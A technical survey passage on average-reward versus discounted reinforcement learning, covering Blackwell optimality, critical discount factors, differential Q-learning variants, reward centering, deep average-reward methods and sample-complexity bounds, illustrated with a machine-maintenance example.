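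*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, a loop of three states with a reward of 3 on one transition and so an average reward of 1 per step. As the discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the discounted value of the state before the reward rises from 6.15 to 101.01. Without the first term of the expansion, the value falls only from 1.15 to 1.01, close to the differential value of 1.

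The expansion also explains the reversal on the machine. "Always careful" has the higher rate, but "always fast" has the higher differential value from a working start. The rate counts for more as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows, and "always careful" becomes the better policy when $1/(1-\gamma)$ passes 21. This is close to the 22 steps after which "always careful" has the higher undiscounted total.

Hutter compared the average reward from the start with the discounted reward from a later time onward, divided by the sum of the remaining discount weights. If both quantities converge as that time moves later, they converge to the same number. This holds for any bounded reward sequence and almost any decreasing sequence of discount weights with a finite sum.

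Either the average reward or the discounted value can fail to converge. Suppose the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average reward converges to 1/2. Under ordinary discounting, the value from step $k$ onward keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 as $k$ grows, because the runs eventually become much longer than the effective horizon. If step $k$ instead has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, about half of the weight remaining at step $k$ falls within the next $k$ steps. The effective horizon then grows in proportion to $k$, and the value converges to 1/2.

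### Blackwell optimality

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it maximises the discounted value from every state for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell proved that every finite decision process has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof in steps:

1. The discounted values of a policy solve a system of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$.
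2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio. It is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors.
3. There are finitely many deterministic policies and states, so there is a last discount factor below 1 at which any two policies swap places.
4. Above that point the ranking never changes, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal all the way to 1.

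A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best reward rate, because the first term of the expansion dominates when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Among policies with equal rates, it has the best differential values, and further terms break any remaining ties. For instance, receiving a reward of 1 now instead of on the next step adds $1 - \gamma$ to the discounted value. This difference vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the earlier reward is worth more at every discount factor below 1.

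In 1969, Veinott turned these successive terms into a series of criteria, starting with the rate and the differential value. In a process with $n$ states, Blackwell optimality requires at most about $n$ of these criteria. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reduced this bound to roughly the square root of $n$ when the rewards are whole numbers of limited size.

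### The critical discount factor

These results suggest a simple recipe, which is to choose a discount factor high enough and use any discounted algorithm. On the machine, anything above 20/21 will do. But finding that number required the repair probability, which a learning agent doesn't know at the start. If the probability of repair is $q$ per step instead of 0.2, the same calculation gives a critical discount factor of $1/(1.25 - q)$ for $q$ below 0.25:

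| Repair probability per step | Reward rate of "always fast" | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.870 |
| 0.2 | 0.857 | 0.952 |
| 0.24 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| 0.249 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 or more | None: fast is at least as good at every discount factor |

The critical factor approaches 1 as the two rates approach each other. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) relates the critical factor to how long actions take to have consequences. That is only part of the explanation, since slower repairs lower the critical factor here. With slower repairs, breakdowns lose so much reward that even a heavily discounted objective favours careful running.

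Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ until the best policy stops changing is not a reliable test. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed that the better of two policies can change any number of times as $\gamma$ rises, and at any chosen values of $\gamma$. In their construction, one action earns 1 and ends the task, while the other leads through a chain of states with fixed rewards. The chain's value is a polynomial in $\gamma$, and the rewards can be chosen so that it crosses 1 at those values. A policy can therefore be optimal over a wide range of discount factors and still be worse than another policy when $\gamma$ is closer to 1.

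Grand-Clément and Petrik also corrected a common mistake. By the usual definition, each Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal above some discount factor. Many authors assumed that solving the problem with any higher factor must return a Blackwell-optimal policy, but another policy may tie with it. In one example, the Blackwell-optimal action is optimal from 1/2 upwards, but a worse action ties with it at exactly 3/4, so a solver could return either one. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is 3/4 in this example.

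They also derived an upper bound on the critical discount factor from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. The proof treats 1 and the critical factor as two distinct roots of the same polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and such roots cannot be arbitrarily close together. The bound is extremely conservative. For the machine, it gives a discount factor about $1.5 \times 10^{-24}$ below 1, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. Linear programming with exact arithmetic can still solve the problem in polynomial time, because the number of digits grows only polynomially.

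Some of this caution is unavoidable. In the worst cases that Allamigeon and colleagues review, $1/(1-\gamma)$ at the critical discount factor grows like $2^{n/3}$ for $n$ states. A general bound requires an assumption such as whole-number rewards and rational probabilities. But when all transitions are deterministic and only the reward rate matters, it is enough for $1/(1-\gamma)$ to exceed $8Wn^3$ for rewards of size at most $W$.

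High discount factors also make learning harder. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a small grid-navigation task whose critical discount factor was about 0.83. Lower factors led to worse policies, and higher ones slowed convergence. In *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) point out that the bounds for discounted policy-gradient methods grow as fast as the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. These bounds still become infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even when the discounted error is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to turn it into an error per step.

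Approximate values cause a further problem. With a discount factor of 0.999, a working machine that is run carefully is worth 1,000, but a careful step is worth only 0.49 more than a fast one, so an error of 0.05% in the values is enough to hide the difference. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) observes that discounted algorithms with factors near 1 do best when such gaps between actions are large.

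### When the discount factor drops out

The discounted value depends on the starting state, so comparing policies by a single number requires some average over states. One natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there. If the starting state comes from the stationary distribution $d_\pi$, the state at every later step has the same distribution. The expected reward is then $g_\pi$ on every step, and

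$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, V_\gamma(\pi, s) = g_\pi + \gamma g_\pi + \gamma^2 g_\pi + \dots = \frac{g_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for all policies, so this average ranks them by reward rate, whatever the discount factor.

The machine shows how odd the consequences can be. With a discount factor of 0.9, "always fast" has the higher value in both states:

| Discount factor 0.9 | Value when working | Value when broken | Average over the policy's own stationary distribution |
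|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 10 | 6.43 | 10 |
| Always fast | 11.51 | 7.40 | 8.57 |

Yet the fast policy has a lower average, because it spends 5/7 of its time broken and the careful one spends none. Comparing the policies in each state holds the state fixed, so it ignores how the policy affects which states the machine visits.

For this reason, the identity does not mean that discounted algorithms maximise the reward rate, a misreading that Naik and colleagues warn against. Q-learning and similar methods choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which is fast running when the discount factor is 0.9. Naik and colleagues give the example of a choice between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 several steps later, where a low discount factor favours the smaller reward.

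The identity does limit how much reward the discounted choice can lose. Let $\pi$ be a discounted-optimal policy in a unichain process, and let $h$ be the differential values of a policy with the best rate $g^*$. In every state, the value of $\pi$ is at least that of the rate-optimal policy, which by the expansion is at least $g^*/(1-\gamma) - \mathrm{span}(h)$. Averaging over the stationary distribution of $\pi$ gives

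$$g^* - g_\pi \le (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{span}(h)$$

The span on the machine is 5, so a discount factor of 0.99 guarantees a rate within 0.05 of the best. A designer who accepts a nearly optimal rate therefore needs to know only a rough upper limit on the span, not the critical discount factor. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this approach, approximating the average-reward problem by a discounted one with a carefully chosen factor.

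### Is discounted control an optimisation problem?

Naik and colleagues argue that the usual discounted formulation fails in large continuing tasks. They start from the definition of an optimal policy, which must have at least as high a value as every other policy in every state. Comparing policies this way gives only a partial order, since one policy may be better in some states and worse in others. This is not a problem when the agent can store a separate action for each state, because some policy is then always best in every state.

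Large problems require *function approximation*, in which a limited set of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, determines the actions in all states. The agent can then represent only some policies, and usually not the optimal one. It should find the best policy it can represent, but the partial order may not identify one.

The machine has only one decision, so it takes another example to show this. Suppose a robot sorts parts that arrive at random, 60% of type A and 40% of type B. It earns 1 for putting an A in the left bin or a B in the right bin, and nothing otherwise. Its camera can't tell the types apart, so it has to use the same rule for both. With a discount factor of 0.8, the values are:

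| Rule | Value when the current part is A | Value when the current part is B | Reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Always right | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Left is better if the current part is an A, and right is better if it is a B. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a higher probability of left always raises the value of starting with an A and lowers the value of starting with a B. A robot that could tell the parts apart would earn 5 from either start, but no rule available to this robot is best in both states. Left still has a higher reward rate than right.

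The title of the 2019 paper is too strong, because discounted control is an optimisation problem once a distribution over starting states is fixed. The standard objective is then to maximise the expected discounted value from that distribution, which gives every policy a single number. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines the discounted objective this way, and Dewanto and Gallagher give it as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods.

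Naik and colleagues anticipated this reply and object that the start-state objective gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life, since the agent may never see the starting states again. The sorting robot example supports their objection. If the first part is always a B, "always right" is better under the start-state objective because it gains 0.2 in discounted value at the start, even though it earns 0.4 per step forever instead of 0.6. If the second part is an A, "always left" is better under the same objective applied from that moment. The objection is weak, however, when the start distribution describes a real situation and the discount factor describes a real preference.

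The two alternatives both give the reward rate exactly: weighting the states by the stationary distribution, as shown above, and letting the discount factor approach 1 before choosing a policy. For the sorting robot, any discount factor above 5/6 is enough to make left the better rule for both parts. But this threshold is unknown in practice, and many discounted algorithms become unstable when the factor is close to 1.

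The reward rate gives each policy a single number only if the starting state doesn't matter. In a multichain process, one policy may have a higher rate than another from some states and a lower rate from others, so the policies are again only partially ordered. The lecture *Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) makes a narrower claim than the original title. It says that the standard discounted objective is not well defined for continuing control with function approximation, and presents the average over the stationary distribution as a sensible remedy.

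*On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 2002) provides a separate answer to the complaint about instability. It compares the discounted and average-reward versions of temporal-difference learning, a method that moves the value estimate for each state towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. For estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features of the state, the paper proves that both versions converge to the same differential values, up to a constant, as the discount factor approaches 1.

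The two versions also behave similarly during learning, but only with suitable scaling. The discounted version has to learn the large constant $g_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, normally through a feature with the same value in every state. Learning deteriorates as the discount factor rises unless that feature's value grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suggested that poor scaling, rather than a fundamental difference, might explain why average-reward methods had done better in earlier experiments. Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the reward rate from each reward, removes the same constant.

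These results address only part of the criticism. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the evaluation of a fixed policy, so their theorem doesn't cover which policy an agent should prefer. The theorem also concerns discount factors close to 1, where the two objectives nearly agree anyway.

### What discounting does well

Discounting is the right choice when the discount factor describes something real, such as an interest rate or a constant risk of stopping for outside reasons. If the factory has more than a 1/21 chance of closing at each step, and a closed factory earns nothing, running the machine fast gives the higher expected total. A reward rate would give the wrong answer there, because it depends only on a distant future that the factory is unlikely to reach.

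Early losses also lower the discounted return, although they don't affect the reward rate. If the machine starts in working order and the discount factor is 0.99, running it fast for the first million steps and carefully from then on gives a discounted return of about 88.8, compared with 100 for running it carefully throughout.

The discounted value responds smoothly to small changes in a policy, while the reward rate may jump, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note. Suppose nobody can repair the machine and the agent runs it fast on one step in a thousand, at random. The machine eventually breaks for good, so the reward rate is 0 instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value drops only from 100 to about 95.5. A smooth objective is easier to improve by small steps, but in this case it barely penalizes a permanent breakdown.

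The main mathematical advantage of discounting is that it makes the standard value update a *contraction*. The update starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected next value. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge from any initial guess. Guaranteeing a 100-fold reduction in error takes 44 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 and 459 rounds with 0.99.

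This guarantee does not hold without discounting. In the process that alternates between rewards of 2 and 0, the undiscounted calculation, started from zero, gives a difference between the two states' values that switches between 2 and 0 indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference converges to about 1.05, close to the true differential gap of 1. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that the average-reward operator is not a contraction in any norm. Each round of the calculation leaves a constant added to all the values unchanged, so that part of an error never shrinks.

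Discounted theory also works for every class of decision process. Average-reward algorithms often assume a unichain or weakly communicating process, and checking the unichain condition is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known. A lower discount factor can also help when data is limited, because it reduces the variance of policy-gradient estimates, though it adds some bias. Dewanto and Gallagher cite work by Petrik and Scherrer suggesting that, when rewards are rare, lowering the factor may reduce the error in the estimated values by more than it distorts the objective.

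## Learning a reward rate from experience

Howard's policy iteration needs the transition probabilities, but an agent that learns by trial and error observes only states, actions and rewards. It has to estimate both the best reward rate and the differential values from these, and each estimate depends on the other.

Most algorithms for this purpose store an *action value* $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The correct action values satisfy

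$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) - g^* + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q(s',a')$$

This is the optimality equation with a separate value for each action. For the machine, with the working state's value set to 0, the action values are 0 for running carefully, −0.5 for running fast and −5 for waiting for repair. An agent with these values can choose the best action without knowing any probabilities.

### Update rules

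After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward and next state it has just observed. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta = R - \bar R + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\bar R$ is the current estimate of the reward rate, and $S'$ is the next state. The agent then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(S,A)$, where the step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The main algorithms share this rule and differ in how they obtain $\bar R$.

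Schwartz's R-learning stores the rate as a separate number. It changes the rate only after steps on which the agent took the action it currently thinks best, and not after exploratory steps:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\left(R + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - \max_{a} Q(S,a) - \bar R\right)$$

The rule has its own step size $\beta$, which the user must tune alongside $\alpha$. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* calls this a known weakness of the algorithm. Schwartz also gave no proof that the estimates converge.

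Relative-value-iteration (RVI) Q-learning was the first major alternative with a general convergence proof. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced it in 1998. It subtracts a *reference value* $f(Q)$ in place of a separate rate estimate. In the simplest case, $f(Q)$ is the value of one fixed state-action pair. This works because adding a constant to all the values gives another solution, and exactly one such shift makes the reference value equal the reward rate. If the reference pair is careful running, the machine's three action values converge to 1, 0.5 and −4.

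Differential Q-learning, by Wan and colleagues, stores the rate separately again but updates it from the same error as the values:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

To see one update, suppose the agent's current estimates are 0 for careful running, 1 for fast running, −3 for waiting and 0.8 for the rate. The agent runs the machine fast, earns 3, and the machine breaks. The error is

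$$\delta = 3 - 0.8 + (-3) - 1 = -1.8$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of fast running falls from 1 to 0.82. Differential Q-learning with $\eta = 0.5$ lowers the rate estimate from 0.8 to 0.71, and R-learning with $\beta = 0.05$ lowers it to 0.719. RVI Q-learning changes the value of fast running by the same amount if every value in its table starts 0.8 higher. Its rate estimate stays at 0.8 because this step did not update the reference pair.

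If the machine had survived the step, the error would have been +2.2, and Differential Q-learning would have raised the rate estimate to 0.91. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimates move back and forth. They settle only if the step size gradually decreases.

A plain average of the rewards received is a simpler estimate, but it measures the rate of the policy that the agent follows while learning. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between careful and fast running earns 8/9 per step, while the best rate is 1. Using the temporal-difference error avoids this problem because its expected value at the correct solution is zero for every state and action, so the solution doesn't depend on how often the agent tries each one.

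Wan and colleagues compared their algorithm with RVI Q-learning on a queueing task. Customers with priorities 1, 2, 4 and 8 ask for one of ten servers, and the agent earns a reward equal to the priority of each customer it accepts. Both algorithms ran 30 times for 80,000 steps at each setting, with random exploration on 10% of steps. Reward rates typically started near 2.2, the rate earned by accepting every customer, and levelled off near 2.6, compared with an optimum of about 2.7.

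Differential Q-learning learned at a similar speed over a wide range of settings. RVI Q-learning did as well with the best reference pair, but its speed depended strongly on which of the 88 state-action pairs was the reference. Good reference pairs were ones that an optimal policy visits often, such as accepting a priority-8 customer when two servers are free, so picking one in advance requires knowing much of the solution. Pairs with all ten servers free were poor references because that situation rarely occurs.

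When steps vary in length, SMART, an extension of R-learning, subtracts the reward rate multiplied by the step's duration. It estimates the rate as total reward divided by total time. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation* replaces that estimate with a modified harmonic mean of the reward rates on individual steps, and reports better results on a two-state example and on Bitcoin trading data. The harmonic mean is the right average for speeds over equal distances, but it generally differs from reward per unit time. For example, if two steps each last one unit of time and earn rewards of 1 and 3, the reward rate is 2 but the harmonic mean is 1.5.

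### Why the estimates converge

The usual proof for discounted Q-learning relies on contraction, which is unavailable here because an error shared by all the values never shrinks. The replacement proof treats learning as motion along a smooth path. When the step sizes are small and decreasing, the random noise averages out, and the table of values follows the differential equation

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = T(Q) - f(Q) - Q$$

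where $T(Q)$ is the expected reward plus the expected best next value, and $f(Q)$ is a single number subtracted from every entry.

To show that this path reaches a solution, compare it with a second path, $Y$, that starts from the same table but subtracts the true rate $g^*$. Along the second path, the largest distance from any given solution never grows, and the path converges to some solution. The two paths always differ by the same amount $c$ in every entry, because adding a constant to the values adds the same constant to $T$. If $f$ rises by $u$ when every entry rises by 1, then

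$$\frac{dc}{dt} = g^* - f(Y) - u\,c$$

Once $Y$ has settled, $c$ converges to the level at which $f(Q) = g^*$. The reference value $f(Q)$ thus stabilizes the level of the values, as discounting does in discounted methods. When all the values are too high, $f(Q)$ is also too high, so the next updates lower them.

The same argument applies to Differential Q-learning. Each update changes the rate estimate by $\eta$ times the change in the table, so the estimate always equals a constant plus $\eta$ times the sum of the table's entries. The algorithm is therefore a form of RVI Q-learning in which the reference value is proportional to that sum and the rewards are shifted by a constant.

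Wan and colleagues proved convergence for communicating processes, provided that the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often and no pair vastly more often than another. They also assumed that the solution is unique up to a constant. This is true of the machine but not of every communicating process, and the robot with two rooms is a counterexample. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, credit a 2022 paper by Wan and Sutton with proving convergence for all weakly communicating processes.

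The requirement to keep trying every action can cause failures. Suppose the agent has learned that careful running is best but still picks an action at random on 10% of steps. Its reward rate falls only from 1 to 0.978, but the machine now breaks down about once every 45 steps instead of never.

The lack of a contraction also complicates evaluating a fixed policy. Some earlier analyses assumed that the features describing a state cannot represent a constant, which excludes a simple table of values. Others proved convergence only to a limit that varies from run to run. Tian and colleagues instead used the fact that centred differential values average zero under the stationary distribution, which determines the additive constant. Their correction contains a product of two averages. A single sample would give a biased estimate of this product, so their main algorithm draws from two independent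 runs of the policy. As in the discounted case, the amount of data it needs grows with the square of a condition number, which measures how hard the chain and features make the problem. Earlier bounds mostly grew with the fourth power.

### Reward centering

Subtracting an estimate of the rate also helps algorithms that keep a discount factor. Reward centering, by Naik and colleagues, removes the constant $g_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ from discounted values by using

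$$\delta = R - \bar R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)$$

In the version for Q-learning, the rate estimate changes by $\eta\alpha\delta$, as in Differential Q-learning. If $\gamma$ is 1, the two algorithms are identical.

Naik and colleagues tested this on the queueing task with 50 runs per setting. They recorded the size of the learned values in states that occurred late in training:

| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
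|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.78 | 12.95 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1434.47 |
| Centred Q-learning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

For reward rates between 2.2 and 2.7, the constant at a discount factor of 0.999 is between 2,200 and 2,700. The uncentred learner was therefore still far from the correct values when training ended. Its reward rate also fell at high discount factors over a broad range of step sizes. With centering, performance kept improving up to a discount factor of 1 for many settings.

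Centering also makes the learner less sensitive to arbitrary choices in how designers specify rewards. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a continuing task. Yet when Naik and colleagues added constants between −8 and 8 to the queueing rewards, ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the variants, while centred Q-learning behaved much the same. The results were similar on three other tasks without resets: moving a puck to changing goals, holding a pendulum upright and catching falling fruit. The last two included tests with neural networks.

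A poor estimate of the reward rate reduces the benefit of centring. If the estimate is off by $k$, every centred value is off by $k/(1-\gamma)$. In one experiment, Naik and colleagues evaluated a policy with a reward rate of 0.25 using data from a policy that earned about 0.5. A plain average of rewards converged to 0.5. The value error fell quickly as the estimate passed through 0.25, then rose sharply. With a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining rate error of 0.25 shifts the values by about 25. An estimate based on the temporal-difference error stayed much closer to 0.25.

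Reward centering does not suit episodic tasks. In a maze where every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the exit, the best policy is the shortest route. Centering turns every reward into 0, so every route has the same return.

### Neural networks and resets

In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of values. Most deep average-reward experiments use robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The six standard tasks are Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid and Swimmer, and in each the robot earns reward mainly by moving forward.

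*Trust-region policy optimisation* (TRPO) improves a policy in small steps. The exact gain from switching policies is the average improvement $A(s)$ under the *new* policy's stationary distribution, but the agent only has data from the old policy. If the two policies are similar enough, the old distribution is a good substitute. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* introduces ATRPO, the average-reward version of TRPO. In each round, ATRPO averages the rewards in the latest batch, subtracts that average from each reward, trains a network on the differential values and makes a limited policy change.

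How far an ATRPO update can safely move the policy depends on how quickly the Markov chain approaches its stationary distribution. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) explain that the bound behind ATRPO uses Kemeny's constant, the average time to reach a state drawn at random from that distribution. They say ATRPO outperforms ordinary TRPO on MuJoCo, especially on long tasks.

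ATRPO discards its data after each policy change. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old data, so it usually needs less experience. One of its networks chooses actions, others estimate their values, and a bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring. Two groups have built average-reward versions:

| | RVI-SAC | ASAC |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hisaki and Ono | Adamczyk and colleagues |
| Rate estimate | Smoothed average of the estimated values in each batch | Trainable number that follows the average reward, with bonus, in each batch |
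| Baselines | SAC with several discount factors; ARO-DDPG | ARO-DDPG, ATRPO and APO; SAC in a supplementary test |
| Repetitions | 10 per task | 20 per task |
| Result | At least as good as SAC with its best discount factor on five of six tasks; ahead of ARO-DDPG on all six | Fastest learning and best final performance among the average-reward methods |

ARO-DDPG is an earlier average-reward method that reuses old data but has no randomness bonus, and APO is an average-reward relative of TRPO. Both papers present their main comparisons as learning curves, so the rankings are clearer than the margins. RVI-SAC fell short of SAC on one task, HalfCheetah. In the ASAC tests, the three baselines failed to make meaningful progress on some tasks, including Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. None of these baselines has SAC's randomness bonus, so the results don't isolate the effect of the average-reward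 objective.

SAC needs a discount factor of about 0.999 on Swimmer, where its usual value of 0.99 gives poor results, but Hisaki and Ono found that 0.999 did worse than 0.99 on the other five tasks. RVI-SAC, which has no discount factor to tune, matched the better SAC setting on Swimmer and matched or beat SAC with 0.99 on every other task except HalfCheetah.

Robots in four of the six tasks can fall, which ends the episode. If the reward were 0 from then on, every policy that eventually falls would have a reward rate of 0. ATRPO, RVI-SAC and ASAC instead treat a fall as a step that returns the robot to its starting position and incurs a *reset cost*. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward rate minus the reset cost times the number of falls per step. This treats every fall as recoverable, although a fall might destroy a real robot.

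ATRPO uses a fixed cost of 100 for each fall. Hisaki and Ono tried costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, and found that 10 worked best and the others reduced performance. In RVI-SAC, the user therefore sets an acceptable frequency of falls, and the algorithm adjusts the cost during training until the robot meets it. This is a simple case of learning under a limit on long-run cost. RVI-SAC also outperformed SAC on Ant when both used this adjustment, so the different treatment of falls doesn't explain its whole advantage.

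ASAC sets the reset penalty to about ten times the average reward, so a fall cancels the reward from roughly ten ordinary steps. The penalty therefore scales with the rewards, but it becomes a bonus for falling when the average reward is negative. Adamczyk and colleagues describe how to choose the best reset penalty, and even how to define it, as an open question.

### How much data a learner needs

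Errors in the estimated transition probabilities matter more when the states differ more in value. Suppose an agent estimates the probabilities $\hat p$ from data and uses them to predict a policy's reward rate. In a unichain process, the error in the prediction is exactly

$$\hat g_\pi - g_\pi = \sum_s \hat d(s) \sum_{s'} \left(\hat p_\pi(s' \mid s) - p_\pi(s' \mid s)\right) h_\pi(s')$$

where $\hat d$ is the stationary distribution under the estimated probabilities. If the agent thinks that fast running breaks the machine with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, it expects the machine to work a third of the time. The predicted rate is too high by $\tfrac13 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{30}{7} = \tfrac17$, which makes fast and careful running look equally good.

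Three quantities commonly measure the difficulty of a problem. The span is the most direct, because it limits how much a wrong prediction of the next state can matter. The diameter is at least as large as the span when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it can be much larger. For example, a room that takes a thousand steps to reach makes the diameter large, but the span can remain small if the reward there is only slightly higher than in the other rooms. The mixing time measures how long the chain takes to approach its stationary distribution under the slowest policy. It is also at least on the order of the span, and it is infinite for the robot with two rooms, which never leaves its current room under "always stay".

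Research in 2026 tightened the bounds for several kinds of learner. Zurek and Chen studied the *plug-in* method, which estimates transition probabilities by counting and then solves the estimated process. In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) analysed Q-learning with a discount factor that changes during training. Arda and Eryilmaz analysed policy mirror descent, which shifts probability towards better actions while penalising large changes to the policy. In the table, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is an upper limit on the span (at least 1), $D$ is the diameter, $t$ is the mixing time and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the reward rate. Rewards or costs lie between 0 and 1, and the table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

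| Learner | Samples needed | Assumption about the process | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in with a discount factor, Zurek and Chen | $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ | Weakly communicating, with $H$ known | Simulator |
| Plug-in without discounting, Zurek and Chen | $SAD/\varepsilon^2$ | Communicating | Simulator |
| Q-learning, best rate only, Jiao and colleagues | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^3$ | Weakly communicating | Simulator |
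| Q-learning, nearly optimal policy, Jiao and colleagues | $SAH^5/\varepsilon^5$ | Weakly communicating | Simulator |
| Policy mirror descent with a table, Arda and Eryilmaz | $S(A+t)\,t^2\chi^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Every policy visits all states and is aperiodic | Simulator |
| Policy mirror descent with $d$ features, Arda and Eryilmaz | $d\,t^3\chi^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Same | One continuous run |

A simulator in this sense can sample the next state from any state and action on request. An agent controlling a real machine can't do this, because it must wait for the machine to break before it can learn anything about repairs.

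The plug-in bounds are the best possible, up to constants, when the learner fixes the number of samples for each state-action pair in advance. Zurek and Chen proved a matching lower bound of order $SAD\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The processes in their proof have a span of the same order as their diameter $D$, so the bound also holds with the span in place of $D$. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, the known lower bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

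Earlier upper bounds contained extra logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$ because the estimated values and the estimated probabilities come from the same samples and are not independent. Previous proofs handled this dependence by fixing the value of one state at a trial number, so that the other values no longer depended on samples from that state. They used a grid of trial numbers, which had to become finer as the data or the planning horizon grew. Zurek and Chen noticed that the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation at that state always increases with the trial number, so checking one number below the estimated value and one above it bounds everything in between. They call this technique Bellman residual bracketing.

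These guarantees cover the worst case and can be extremely loose for an easy problem. On the machine, choosing the wrong policy reduces the rate by 1/7, or 1/21 after rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The undiscounted plug-in theorem requires more than 50 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee a smaller error than that with 95% confidence. By direct calculation, about 240 samples each of fast running and waiting for repair give a 95% chance of choosing the right policy. Zurek and Chen say they did not try to optimise the constants.

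The discounted plug-in method can also choose the wrong policy when it has little data. Zurek and Chen's formula raises the discount factor as the number of samples grows. With the machine's exact span and 95% confidence, the factor stays below the critical value of 20/21 until there are about 1,700 samples per pair. Until then, the method would choose fast running even if its estimated probabilities were perfect.

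The Q-learning guarantees are much weaker. With a span of 10 and a permitted error of 0.01, $H/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^5$, while $H^5/\varepsilon^5$ is $10^{15}$. These are upper bounds, so Q-learning may need far less data. Jiao and colleagues improved on earlier results for similarly simple methods, whose bounds for finding a policy grew with the seventh or eighth power of $1/\varepsilon$. Their learner does not require the span in advance, and sharing the work among $M$ agents divides the number of samples per agent by $M$. They cite a more complicated method by Lee and colleagues (2025) that stores no transition model and needs only about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

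In the bounds for policy mirror descent, $\chi$ is an upper bound on the ratio of the time the optimal policy spends in any state to the time the current policy spends there. Learning is slow if the current policy rarely visits a state that the optimal policy visits often. Arda and Eryilmaz avoid infinite ratios by assuming that every policy visits every state. The machine violates this assumption because "always careful" never returns to the broken state, but the paper also discusses an extension to unichain processes. Its lower bounds match the number of samples needed to estimate the action values, not the number needed for the whole algorithm.

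### Practical weaknesses

An error in the rate estimate is more serious without discounting, because the equation for the action values has a solution only if the rate is exactly right. If an agent fixed its estimate for the machine at 8/9, the values would keep rising by about 1/9 per round of updates. RVI Q-learning and Differential Q-learning correct such drift through feedback, but that feedback also allows errors in the values to affect the rate estimate. Neural networks make this problem worse. When Hisaki and Ono used a single reference pair on Ant, performance depended on the choice of pair. When they instead used the average value in each batch, performance was significantly worse without smoothing.

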